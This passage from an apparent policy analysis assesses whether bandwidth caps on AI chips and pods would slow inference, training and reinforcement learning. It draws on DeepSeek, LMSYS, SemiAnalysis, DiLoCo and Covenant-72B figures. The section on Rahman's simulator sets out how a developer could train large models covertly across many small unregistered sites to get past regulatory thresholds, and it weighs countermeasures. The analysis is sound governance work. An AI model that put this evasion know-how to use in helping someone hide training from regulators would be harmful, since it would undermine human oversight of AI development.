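Prefill puts more load on the links because tokens pass through the model faster. By the same formula, a prefill GPU would send about 45 GB/s, nearly the full bandwidth of its network card. V3's four-server routing rule can reduce this to about 20 GB/s.

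At the speed that LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) measured on 2,000-token prompts, the Blackwell rack's expert traffic would come close to the H800's bandwidth limit. That traffic uses about a sixth of the rack's NVLink bandwidth, which is 900 GB/s per GPU in each direction. A bandwidth cap that barely slowed inference on one generation of chips could therefore slow it considerably on the next.

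### How fast one user can get an answer

Link speed also limits how quickly each user receives text, because a token must pass through all the layers in turn. Zhao and colleagues calculate this limit for GPUs that each handle 32 tokens at a time. Over a 50 GB/s network card, exchanging data with the experts takes 121 microseconds per layer, and this time doubles because two batches take turns, as in training. V3's 61 layers therefore take 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to at most 67 tokens per second. On a 72-GPU Blackwell rack, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second.

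With four-bit weights, V3 takes up about 336 GB, so all its experts fit inside one eight-GPU server. By the same formula, the limit would then be about 270 tokens per second per user on H800s and 610 on H100s. The H800's bandwidth cap more than halves the theoretical maximum, but both limits are far above the 20 to 22 tokens per second that DeepSeek's users received.

A much stricter cap on every link would slow serving severely. If each GPU could exchange only 1 GB/s with all other GPUs, it could write at most 89 tokens of V3's output per second, about 5% of DeepSeek's average. Training V3 produced up to 10 MB of traffic between servers per token, at about 1,500 tokens per second per GPU. This is close to the load in decode, so with the model laid out in this way, no cap on every link could stop training without also hurting inference. Only models small enough to run on one GPU would be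 unaffected.

### Testing the H800 against the H100

The best way to measure the effect of the bandwidth cap would be to run the same serving software on H800s and H100s, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest substitute is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results on 96 H100s.

In decode, each H100 server generated 17,373 tokens per second, 6.6% fewer than in DeepSeek's own performance test on H800s. For this test, LMSYS simulated V3's technique of guessing several tokens ahead rather than running it. In prefill, the H100 servers were 20% slower than DeepSeek's H800 servers, or about 5% slower when LMSYS simulated a perfectly even spread of work among the experts.

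If NVLink speed had mattered much, the H100s should have had an advantage. But the comparison is weak evidence that it didn't, because DeepSeek had better-tuned software and used more servers for decode. It does show that good software on H800s can at least match a competent attempt on H100s.

LMSYS also measured how much software can compensate for slow communication. Splitting each batch and overlapping the communication of one part with the computation of another raised prefill speed by 27 to 35%. It raised decode speed by 25.5% with large batches but lowered it by 27% with very small ones, because splitting small batches made the GPU's calculations less efficient.

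### The H20 and the value of memory

The H20 has fast links and memory but about 15% of the H100's computing speed, so its serving performance shows how much each of these matters. Somala reports that it generates up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 and has 25% less delay between tokens at low batch sizes. He attributes this mainly to its memory.

Large batches reduce that advantage. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a study with the Chinese company Ant Group, measured DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, each eight-GPU server processed 16,500 input tokens per second and generated 5,700 output tokens per second. H100 servers were about three times as fast at both. The H20 did much better than its computing speed would suggest, but it lost most of its lead in memory-bound work. This result fits Somala's claim that DeepSeek's compact KV cache makes short and medium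 conversations depend more on computing speed.

More recent figures show that computing speed matters little when a server handles a single user. According to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), one H20 server with 141 GB of memory per GPU generated 271 tokens per second, compared with 384 on a B300 server. The B300 server was only 1.42 times as fast, although the B300's total processing performance is about 25 times the H20's.

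Ning and Wentzlaff found a similar result when they compared chip designs. Their best designs within the export rules improved decode by 27% over a restricted baseline chip, but prefill by only 4%. This may be because designers can put more of their budget into memory, which the computing limits don't restrict, while the limited computing speed still constrains prefill. Governments that want chips to remain good at inference therefore need to consider memory at least as carefully as links.

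### Moving the KV cache

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs because a long prompt would otherwise interrupt the answers in progress. This also lets them choose a different batch size for each phase. But the KV cache then has to travel from the GPUs that process the prompt to the GPUs that generate the answer.

Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers. In each one it stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token, a key and a value, at two bytes per number:

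$$80 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.33 \text{ MB per token}$$

A 100,000-token prompt therefore has a cache of about 33 GB. The table gives the time needed to send this cache and the caches of two models whose sizes Zhao and colleagues list.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Time at 50 GB/s (one network card) | Time at 1 GB/s | Time at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
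| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB | 0.14 seconds | 7 seconds | 2 hours |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 328 KB | 33 GB | 0.66 seconds | 33 seconds | 9 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB | 1 second | 52 seconds | 14 hours |

Under the 1 MB/s cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, prefill and decode have to share a pod, because otherwise users would wait nine hours for the first word of an answer. BIS's 1 GB/s limit would also be too low for a busy service to put them in separate pods. DeepSeek's 608 billion input tokens in one day needed about 43 million GB of cache, and sending it to the decode servers would take 3.8 GB/s per server. That is about 1% of what a server's eight network cards can carry, but nine such servers, with 72 GPUs, would need 34 GB/s, 34 times BIS's limit.

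Sending the prompt's text and having the second pod process it again is far faster. At two bytes per token, 100,000 tokens of text take 0.2 seconds to send at 1 MB/s. At the speeds LMSYS measured on shorter prompts, processing them would use about two seconds of an H100 server's time.

Keeping prefill and decode in one pod is not a serious restriction if the pod is large. In SemiAnalysis' May 2026 tests of DeepSeek R1 on the Blackwell rack, each setup used 4 to 12 GPUs for prefill and up to 32 for decode. The largest used 44 GPUs, so all of them would have fit in a fixed 72-GPU pod.

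An operator would lose some flexibility, however. DeepSeek reduced its inference service at night and used the spare servers for research and training, whereas the owner of fixed sets could use idle pods only for small jobs.

### Pods of eight and pods of 72

InferenceX compares NVIDIA's eight-GPU B200 server with the 72-GPU GB200 rack, which uses the same generation of GPU. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing fixed sets of different sizes, because the B200 setups kept each copy of the model's experts within one group of eight GPUs or fewer. But the B200s received their KV caches over a network from separate prefill GPUs, which a strict limit of eight GPUs per pod would rule out.

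SemiAnalysis tested R1 with four-bit weights and with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. The costs are based on hourly rents of $1.95 for each B200 and $2.21 for each GPU in the rack.

| Tokens per second per user | B200: tokens per second per GPU | Rack: tokens per second per GPU | B200: cost per million tokens | Rack: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12,292 | 14,125 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
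| 75 | 6,968 | 9,379 | $0.078 | $0.066 |
| 125 | 941 | 4,130 | $0.58 | $0.15 |
| 200 | 332 | 432 | $1.63 | $1.42 |
| 250 | 193 | 186 | $2.81 | $3.30 |

The small pod costs almost the same as the rack when users receive text slowly, but up to 3.9 times as much at 125 tokens per second. The rack does best at medium speeds because it can spread one copy of the model over 32 GPUs, so each GPU reads 1/32 of the weights from memory at every step, while every eight-GPU group has to read a full copy.

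When each user receives text slowly, batches are so large that rereading the weights adds little time per token. At the highest speeds, batches are so small that slower links can easily carry the traffic. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that an eight-GPU B300 server using InfiniBand was as fast as a GB300 rack at those speeds.

The speed per user at which the rack's lead peaks is uncertain. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 when both served each user 60 tokens per second, but had almost no advantage at 130. By May, it produced 1.2 times as many at 60 and about 4.4 times as many at 125. Software for both systems was changing quickly, so a regulator should not rely too heavily on any single number.

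Customers mostly buy slower, cheaper service. Patel and colleagues put the speed of a typical commercial R1 provider at about 35 tokens per second per user. In the May results, the rack's cost advantage at 45 tokens per second was only 2%. Fast services, and agents that may work through thousands of steps while a user waits, would cost much more to run on small pods.

Good software can also make a small pod faster for one user than a rack. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that runs all of decode as one continuous process on the GPU instead of launching thousands of small ones. TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s running GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, while the best rack result with conventional software was 181. But each TileRT decode server handles only one request at a time, so serving at this speed is expensive.

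### Larger models

The loss is much bigger when a pod is too small to hold the model. The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, but an eight-GPU H200 server, with 1,128 GB, can hold R1 at one byte per weight, while an H100 server cannot. At 50 tokens per second per user, with 8,000-token prompts, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 tokens per second per GPU, at $4.38 per million tokens, while its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens per second at $0.34. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 1,779 tokens per second at $0.35, so a newer GPU with still more memory raised throughput but did not lower the cost per token.

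The thirteenfold gap between the H100 and H200 probably has several causes, including the H200's faster memory and software differences. But H100 servers have to send expert traffic over their network cards, and 50 tokens per second is not far below the limit of 67 that Zhao and colleagues calculated for such cards. At peak throughput, when each user gets text more slowly, the H200's lead shrinks to about 2.2 times.

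The results for several model sizes show no simple trend. For the 2.8-trillion-weight model, the table compares chips from different makers, so that result is weaker evidence about the effect of pod size than the others.

| Model | Weights | Eight-GPU servers compared with 72-GPU racks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | B200 and B300 servers beat the corresponding racks in agent sessions |
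| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 13% fewer tokens per GPU at 25 tokens per second per user; 77% fewer at 125 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 68% fewer tokens per GPU at peak throughput |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | AMD's servers beat NVIDIA's rack on cost in part of the speed range |

The figures for MiniMax and the two Kimi models come from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*. It attributes the racks' poor performance on MiniMax M3 mainly to the software that distributes requests, so the result doesn't prove that small pods are better for such models. A dense model with 70 billion weights fits on one or two GPUs, so neither kind of cap should slow it much.

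According to the same page, NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, struggles to serve Kimi K3. At four bits per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 TB, more than an eight-GPU H100 or H200 server can hold. A 72-GPU Blackwell rack has 13.8 TB of memory, which is ample. Models therefore outgrow a fixed set of eight GPUs well before they outgrow a fixed set of 72.

An operator whose model is too large for one pod could split its layers between two. V3 would then send about 14 KB per token between the pods, whereas spreading the experts across both would require megabytes per token. A 1 GB/s cap would allow about 70,000 tokens per second, perhaps a tenth of what a busy 72-GPU pod can handle. A 1 MB/s cap would allow only about 70 tokens per second, shared among all users. Under the strictest proposals, the largest model that fits in a pod is effectively the largest its owner can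 serve.

### Long agent sessions

AI agents use the hardware differently from chatbots because they work on a task over many steps and reread their history as they go. In AgentX, SemiAnalysis' test based on recorded coding sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens. Nearly all of it repeats earlier steps, so in a typical session the system could read up to 99.2% of the input from a stored KV cache.

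A cap on bandwidth inside the pod matters less when sessions are long. A 100,000-token conversation with V3 has a 7 GB cache, which an H800 needs about 2.1 milliseconds to read from memory. If it has to read the full cache for every token, one GPU can generate at most about 480 tokens per second across all such users. That is about a quarter of DeepSeek's average, so expert traffic during decode also falls to about a quarter.

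LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports a similar measured slowdown, with at most 226 tokens per second per GPU on the improved Blackwell rack for 128,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. Models such as GLM-5.1 can raise the limit by reading only selected parts of the cache.

A cap on bandwidth into and out of a pod becomes a bigger problem as sessions get longer, because the stored cache can't move to another pod. DeepSeek read 56% of its input tokens from a disk cache. At V3's cache size, this averaged 1.2 GB/s per server across the fleet, and DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports a peak of more than 40 GB/s per server. Storage shared by several pods could not supply data at these rates through a 1 MB/s cap.

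Without a stored cache, DeepSeek's prefill servers would have had to process about 2.3 times as many tokens. For a typical AgentX session, the pod could have to process up to 125 times as many, because it would read all 140,000 tokens instead of about 1,100 new ones.

The obvious solution is to put the storage inside the pod and send each conversation back to the pod where it began. Ten thousand sessions of 140,000 tokens would need about 98 TB at V3's cache size, which a rack can hold on solid-state drives. The operator would lose some freedom to balance work between pods, and if a pod failed, its conversations would have to move to other pods as text.

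This solution conflicts with Lucid Computing's proposal to assign requests to pods at random. With 100 pods, a user's next request would reach the pod with the right cache about 1% of the time. The cache would work again if the router remembered which pod held each conversation, but a developer could then send data to a chosen pod as a message in a conversation held there. The bandwidth cap would still limit how much data got through, so the regulator would have to decide whether random routing adds enough protection to justify making agents much more expensive to run.

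## Training across slow links

Since 2023, researchers have narrowed the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for serving, using methods that let groups of chips train mostly independently. Most of these researchers wanted to connect distant data centres or keep a run going when hardware fails, but a method that works over a slow link between cities also works over one between pods.

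### One round of DiLoCo

Ordinary data parallelism averages gradients at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which averages hundreds of times less often.

Every pod starts a round with the same weights, then trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the text. Each pod uses an ordinary optimiser to turn gradients into weight changes. By the end of the round, the pods' weights differ slightly.

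Each pod now subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and the pods average these differences:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

*M* is the number of pods, θ labeled "start" is the shared weights at the beginning of the round, and θ indexed by *m* is pod *m*'s weights at the end of it. The average has one entry per weight, so it is as large as a gradient. The method reduces communication only by sending the average once every *H* steps.

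To finish the round, every pod applies the averaged difference to the starting weights. The simplest way is to subtract it. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two pods move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, their average is 0.08, and both pods begin the next round at 0.92. Douillard and colleagues got poor results from this plain averaging. They did much better with a second, "outer" optimiser that uses momentum. It adds part of the movement from earlier rounds to each update, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds falls faster.

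The main DiLoCo experiment used eight copies of a model with 150 million weights and 500 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data with an exchange at every step. Lower perplexity means the model predicts unseen text better. An ordinary run that made eight times as many updates, and took eight times as long, reached 14.72.

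The copies' weights diverge during a round, so longer rounds make the model worse. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50. Adding copies also helped less and less. Going from 8 copies to 64, which together read eight times as much text, lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model tested had 400 million weights, so it remained unclear whether the method would work at a useful scale.

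### Spreading out the exchange

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because all the pods send their whole update at once and wait for the exchange to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lowers the peak by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronising each at a different step. The pods also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later.

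A hard cap already limits peak bandwidth, so the benefit is that chips no longer wait while updates are sent. They can use the link continuously, and they lose time only if an update takes longer to send than the pod spends training between exchanges.

Google's latest version also lets the pods run without keeping pace with each other. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, connect each group of chips to a central program that collects fragments of the model, merges whatever has arrived, and sends back the result. A group that breaks down misses some exchanges and catches up later. In their experiments, the model has 24 fragments and the groups exchange one at every step, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps.

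The researchers tested eight groups of chips on dense models with up to 9 billion weights and on mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion weights per token. Quality was close to that of ordinary training throughout. A 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% for the ordinary run. They also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run, even though the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest. This tolerance for uneven speeds could let an owner add older chips without interconnect limits to a run on newer chips that have them.

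### Sending less of each update

The other way to save bandwidth is to compress the update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It sends each of these as a rough value in 2 bits and a position in 12 bits, so a block takes 112 bytes.

Each pod slightly shrinks the part of its update that it didn't send, then adds it to its next update. A small change that keeps the same direction therefore builds up until it is large enough to send. This technique, called error feedback, lets the model learn even though each exchange includes only 1.6% of the entries.

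Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression, which matches a comparison with 4-byte numbers, since 4,096 of them take up 16,384 bytes. Other calculations in this field usually assume 2 bytes per entry, which makes the saving 73-fold. With 30 steps between exchanges, the run sent about 2,200 times less data than a run that exchanges 2-byte gradients at every step.

Covenant-72B combined both kinds of saving in one training run of a 72-billion-weight model. Its saving was smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart assumed, but the result makes their assumption look more reasonable than it did in 2024.

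### Splitting a model across slow links

All of these methods require a pod that can hold the whole model. If it can't, the developer has to split the layers between pods. *Swarm Parallelism*, a paper submitted to a 2022 conference, proposed doing this on cheap or scattered machines instead of a dedicated cluster.

When a model is split across pods, the traffic between its parts is harder to reduce than gradient traffic. The pods can't save it up for 30 steps, because no part of the model can train without the others. Compression is the main remaining way to reduce it.

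With 100-fold compression, a 1 MB/s line could carry about 7,000 tokens per second instead of 70 for a model as wide as DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, a single pair of pods would need 67 years to process V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens. A developer could run many such pairs in parallel and combine them with DiLoCo, but each additional copy of the model contributes less.

### The largest runs

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative pre-training run over the internet as of March 2026. Two months later, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, still listed it as the largest published run based on DiLoCo.

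| Run | Weights | Sites | Links between sites | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 112 H100s in total | Internet | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Internet | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2 to 5 Gb/s | Close to ordinary training in Google's tests |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Roughly 25 or fewer on average | Internet | 67.1% on MMLU |

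The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the models themselves. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. Consilience did no better than chance, but its developers were still training it, and they used a different method that exchanges data at every step. INTELLECT-1 scored 9 points lower than Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text.

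The number of Covenant sites in the table is an estimate. Each site read about 393,000 tokens per step, and the main phase covered 1.09 trillion tokens in at least 110,000 steps, so about 25 sites on average would have been enough. Each site had at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Anyone could join, and a validator scored each site's updates to keep out faulty or dishonest ones.

Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, scored about 1.5 points more on MMLU than two models trained in ordinary data centres, LLM360's K2 with 65 billion weights and Llama 2 70B. Both did better than Covenant-72B on four of the seven tests. That is a good result for a run over the internet, but it doesn't measure the loss from slow links, because the three models learned from different text and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Measuring the loss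 would require training the same 72-billion-weight model on the same data in a single cluster.

Google's tests are better controlled but smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports an average benchmark score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. It also reports that training the 12-billion-weight model across four regions was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training.

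These speeds are low for a data centre but high compared with the proposed caps. Even 0.84 Gb/s is 105 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. Training Covenant-72B also took only about a seventh as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has published a run at the scale of the leading models over links as slow as the strictest caps.

### When a cap slows training

Whether a cap slows a low-communication run depends on how long an update takes to send compared with how long the pod trains between exchanges:

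$$r = \frac{S}{c \times B \times H \times t}$$

*S* is the size of the uncompressed update in bytes, *c* is the compression factor, *B* is the bandwidth cap in bytes per second in each direction, *H* is the number of local steps between exchanges, *t* is the length of a step in seconds, and *r* is the ratio of exchange time to the time spent on local steps. If the pods stop to exchange updates, the run takes 1 + *r* times as long as it would if exchanges were instant. If they keep training during the exchange, the cap doesn't slow the run until *r* passes 1, after which the run takes *r* times as long.

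The table shows how long one update takes to send at several speeds, with *r* in brackets. It covers an 8-billion-weight model, whose update is 16 GB at two bytes per entry, and a 671-billion-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3, whose update is 1,342 GB. Assuming ten-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps, each pod trains for 1,000 seconds per round.

| Cap in each direction | 8 billion weights, full update | 8 billion, compressed 100-fold | 671 billion weights, full update | 671 billion, compressed 100-fold |
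|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 36 hours (128) | 21 minutes (1.3) | 124 days (10,700) | 30 hours (107) |
| 1 MB/s | 4.4 hours (16) | 2.7 minutes (0.16) | 15.5 days (1,340) | 3.7 hours (13) |
| 100 Mb/s, an ordinary internet line | 21 minutes (1.3) | 13 seconds (0.01) | 30 hours (107) | 18 minutes (1.1) |
| 1 GB/s, BIS's 2023 example | 16 seconds (0.02) | 0.16 seconds (below 0.01) | 22 minutes (1.3) | 13 seconds (0.01) |
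| 200 GB/s, one H800's NVLink | 0.08 seconds (below 0.01) | Under 0.001 seconds (below 0.01) | 6.7 seconds (0.01) | 0.07 seconds (below 0.01) |

The H800's bandwidth cap would not slow this kind of traffic. Even sending the larger model's full gradient at every step would take 6.7 of the ten seconds.

Under BIS's 1 GB/s cap, taking 100 local steps between exchanges would reduce the larger model's slowdown to about 1.3 times without compression. At ordinary internet speed, a developer would need both local steps and compression.

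The 1 MB/s cap still slows training of the larger model 13-fold after both savings. V3's pre-training took 54 days, so the same run would take about two years. Under the 1 Mb/s cap that Scher and Thiergart calculated, it would take almost 16 years. Neither cap slows the smaller model much, but a single pod could train that model on its own.

Savings of 100-fold in both frequency and compression go beyond what Covenant-72B demonstrated. With its settings of 30 steps between exchanges and 73-fold compression, a 1 MB/s cap would slow the 671-billion-weight run about 61-fold, from 54 days to nine years. Removing the slowdown with 100-fold compression would require more than 1,300 steps between exchanges. Douillard and colleagues tried up to 2,000 steps, but on a model with 150 million weights, and the quality fell. The recent larger experiments used 24 and 30 steps.

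The formula also assumes that a pod receives only one update per round. In Covenant-72B, each site downloaded the compressed updates of all the selected sites and averaged them itself. Downloading 25 updates of about 2 GB each, or 50 GB in total, would take 14 hours at 1 MB/s after every 30 steps. A central program like Google's could add the updates first, but the sites choose different entries to send, so the sum would be much larger than any single update. A limit on incoming traffic may therefore slow this method more than the table shows, unless the regulator leaves that direction open for loading models.

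A larger model's updates take longer to send, but drift between its copies seems to do less harm. Rahman draws the point about drift from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo's results change with scale.

### Rahman's simulator

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate how large a model a developer could train in secret. In his scenario, the developer spreads its chips over many small sites connected by ordinary 100 Mb/s internet lines with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Each site stays just below the computing power of 16 H100s, the level at which the strictest published proposal would require registration.

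He gives the developer up to 740 days. This limit comes from the idea that a very long run is pointless when chips, methods and budgets are improving quickly, because someone who starts later will overtake it. At current growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed progress sharply, longer runs would be worthwhile, and the limit would rise to about two years.

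The simulator starts from the total number of operations the chips perform and multiplies it by an efficiency factor:

$$\eta = \eta_H \times \eta_{\text{comp}} \times \eta_{\text{rep}} \times \eta_{\text{act}}$$

The factor for *H* covers the loss from infrequent exchanges, which is 2 to 10% in his runs. Compression causes a 1% loss, a figure he bases on Covenant-72B. The biggest loss comes from averaging many copies that have drifted apart, with a factor that ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. The last factor applies only if the developer splits the layers between sites.

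A small site has only enough memory for a small model, and beyond some point, training a small model further is a poor use of computing power. To account for this, Rahman also estimates how much computation an ordinary run would need to produce a model of the same quality.

| Target (operations) | Sites | Weights | Efficiency | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91 billion | 80% | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
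| 10²⁵ | 34 | 160 billion | 37% | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 250 billion | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 180 billion | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The efficiency rises again in the last row because the developer there splits each model between two sites and exchanges updates every three steps.

A proposed treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, the European Union's AI Act adds duties at 10²⁵, and a California law does so at 10²⁶. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed all three thresholds with unregistered hardware.

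His results support that claim much better than his further claim that such models could be as capable as current frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. His cheapest setup for that much computation costs $2.3 billion and produces a model equivalent to one from an ordinary run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. He argues that this adjustment is too harsh, since developers often deliberately overtrain a model to make it cheaper to run. That is reasonable for modest overtraining, but the overtraining here is 31-fold.

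The estimates for large runs also go far beyond the experimental evidence. Rahman fitted his main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extended them to as many as 250 times more copies. He says the figures above 10²⁶ operations are very uncertain. He also assumes that the developer has enough good text and that nobody reports the operation for up to two years. However, some of his estimates may be too pessimistic, because he usually assumes that performance gets worse beyond the tested range, and Covenant-72B did better than several of his earlier assumptions.

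### What he recommends instead of bandwidth caps

Rahman rates a range of countermeasures and advises against capping the bandwidth of AI sites. The sites in his scenario are hidden, so a government would have to slow internet connections generally to be sure of reaching them, which he says would place an extreme burden on the public. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford a fast line, and a state running such a programme would not be bound by the limit.

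He also doubts that the traffic could be detected. A site would need less than 40 Mb/s, while an average American connection uploads at 57 Mb/s and downloads at 310 Mb/s, and most internet traffic is encrypted.

Memory is a better target for regulation. Existing and proposed thresholds count only computing power, so a developer can stay under them with older chips that have more memory relative to their speed. Fifty A100s have about the same computing power as 16 H100s, but 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280 GB. Rahman would require registration of any site that exceeds a limit on either computing power or memory. The largest model a hidden site could hold would then fall from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion, and the developer would need about five times as many sites for the same quality. This would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run by only about half, so most of the benefit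 would come from the greater chance that someone notices one of the sites.

The memory limit may weaken. In *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training*, Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2025) let each site update only a fixed part of the weights between exchanges and freeze the rest, which substantially reduces the peak memory that training needs. The Apple researchers tested this on a model with 1.3 billion weights, so its effect on a limit of 91 billion weights is unknown.

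Rahman's other recommendations apply to any training method. He wants a registry that tracks who owns chips and where they are, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice. A distributed run needs more chips and staff than a central one, so these measures work better against it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, discusses the memory limit and adds that governments could lower the cluster size that triggers monitoring, though this would require more intrusive tracking. He also includes restrictions on distributed-training research in a regime for restraining AI, since a published method is difficult to take back.

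### Hidden sites and declared data centres

Two months after Rahman's paper, Sarbakysh and Moskvin called network limits "a promising approach". Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 1 Mb/s calculation, supervised the prototype and gave Rahman extensive comments. The two papers reach different conclusions because they cover different caps and owners.

Rahman considers a developer who hides chips that have no limiter. He asks whether a regulator can safely ignore small clusters because they have only internet connections, and concludes that it cannot. Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead consider an operator who has declared a data centre and agreed to slow its internal links far below their normal speed. An auditor knows where the pods are and can check them, and the limit does not affect the neighbours' broadband.

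The speeds differ too, and Rahman's own calculations show how much this matters. He gives the cheapest hardware for a 10²⁵ run at different line speeds:

| Line speed | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

The prototype's 1 MB/s is 8 Mb/s, just below the speed in the last row. Cutting the speed from 100 to 10 Mb/s makes the run 90 times more expensive, although part of the extra money buys a larger and better model. Rahman's argument against bandwidth caps therefore rests mostly on governments being unable to impose them on hidden sites. His figures suggest that a cap of this size would be a serious obstacle if it could be enforced.

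A government could also set a lower limit. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that, with a year's preparation, limiters could securely hold links to 100 Kb/s. At that speed, sending the compressed update of a 671-billion-weight model would take 12 days. But a busy 72-GPU rack needs about 100 times that speed for its text traffic alone, so the operator would lose most of the rack's output.

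A limit built into the chips would also apply at hidden sites. Rahman writes that the fixed set in the RAND report would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on, although it would not affect evaders who use chips already sold.

The speed of a fixed set's slow path also affects whether the set would block DiLoCo. The 1 GB/s in BIS's 2023 example is 80 times the speed of the 100 Mb/s internet lines in Rahman's simulation of hidden sites. A developer who legally bought 256-chip sets of that kind would have this faster connection between them and 16 times as many chips at each end.

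## Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other work between training and inference

Interconnect limits rely on pre-training sending far more data between pods than serving does. But AI companies also spend a lot of computing on work that is neither, and much of it sends very little data between pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their cap may not work against reinforcement learning, or against fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, and they tested neither.

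### How a reinforcement-learning run divides its chips

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at its tasks, which is the same work as answering users. Developers often assign this work to a large group of chips, called workers, that hold copies of the model. A smaller group, called the trainer, receives the attempts as text, calculates the gradients, updates the weights and sends them to the workers.

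Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for training on scattered computers, used reinforcement learning to train a model of 32 billion weights over the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the trainer was one trusted cluster and the workers were computers belonging to outside contributors, who could join or leave during the run. In each round, the workers generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming, and the trainer made eight updates from those 4,096 answers. The workers did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the trainer.

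A round took the trainer about 22 minutes. Sending the 62 GB of new weights to the workers took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 Mb/s. The trainer hardly had to wait, because the workers kept generating text with an older version while they received the new one. In a trial on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the model learned as well as in an ordinary run even when the workers' weights were four steps out of date.

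The workers sent very little data back to the trainer. If every answer ran to 10,000 tokens, the longest target in the main run, all 4,096 would total about 82 MB at two bytes per token. The workers sent little besides text because the trainer itself calculated the token probabilities that the learning method needs. Prime Intellect kept the asynchronous design for its next model, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a way to update the workers' weights while they are still generating.

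### Sending only the weights that change

The trainer in a run like INTELLECT-2 doesn't have to send every weight each round. If it did, the 1 MB/s cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose would stop the run, because 62 GB would take 17 hours to leave the trainer's pod, 47 times as long as a round.

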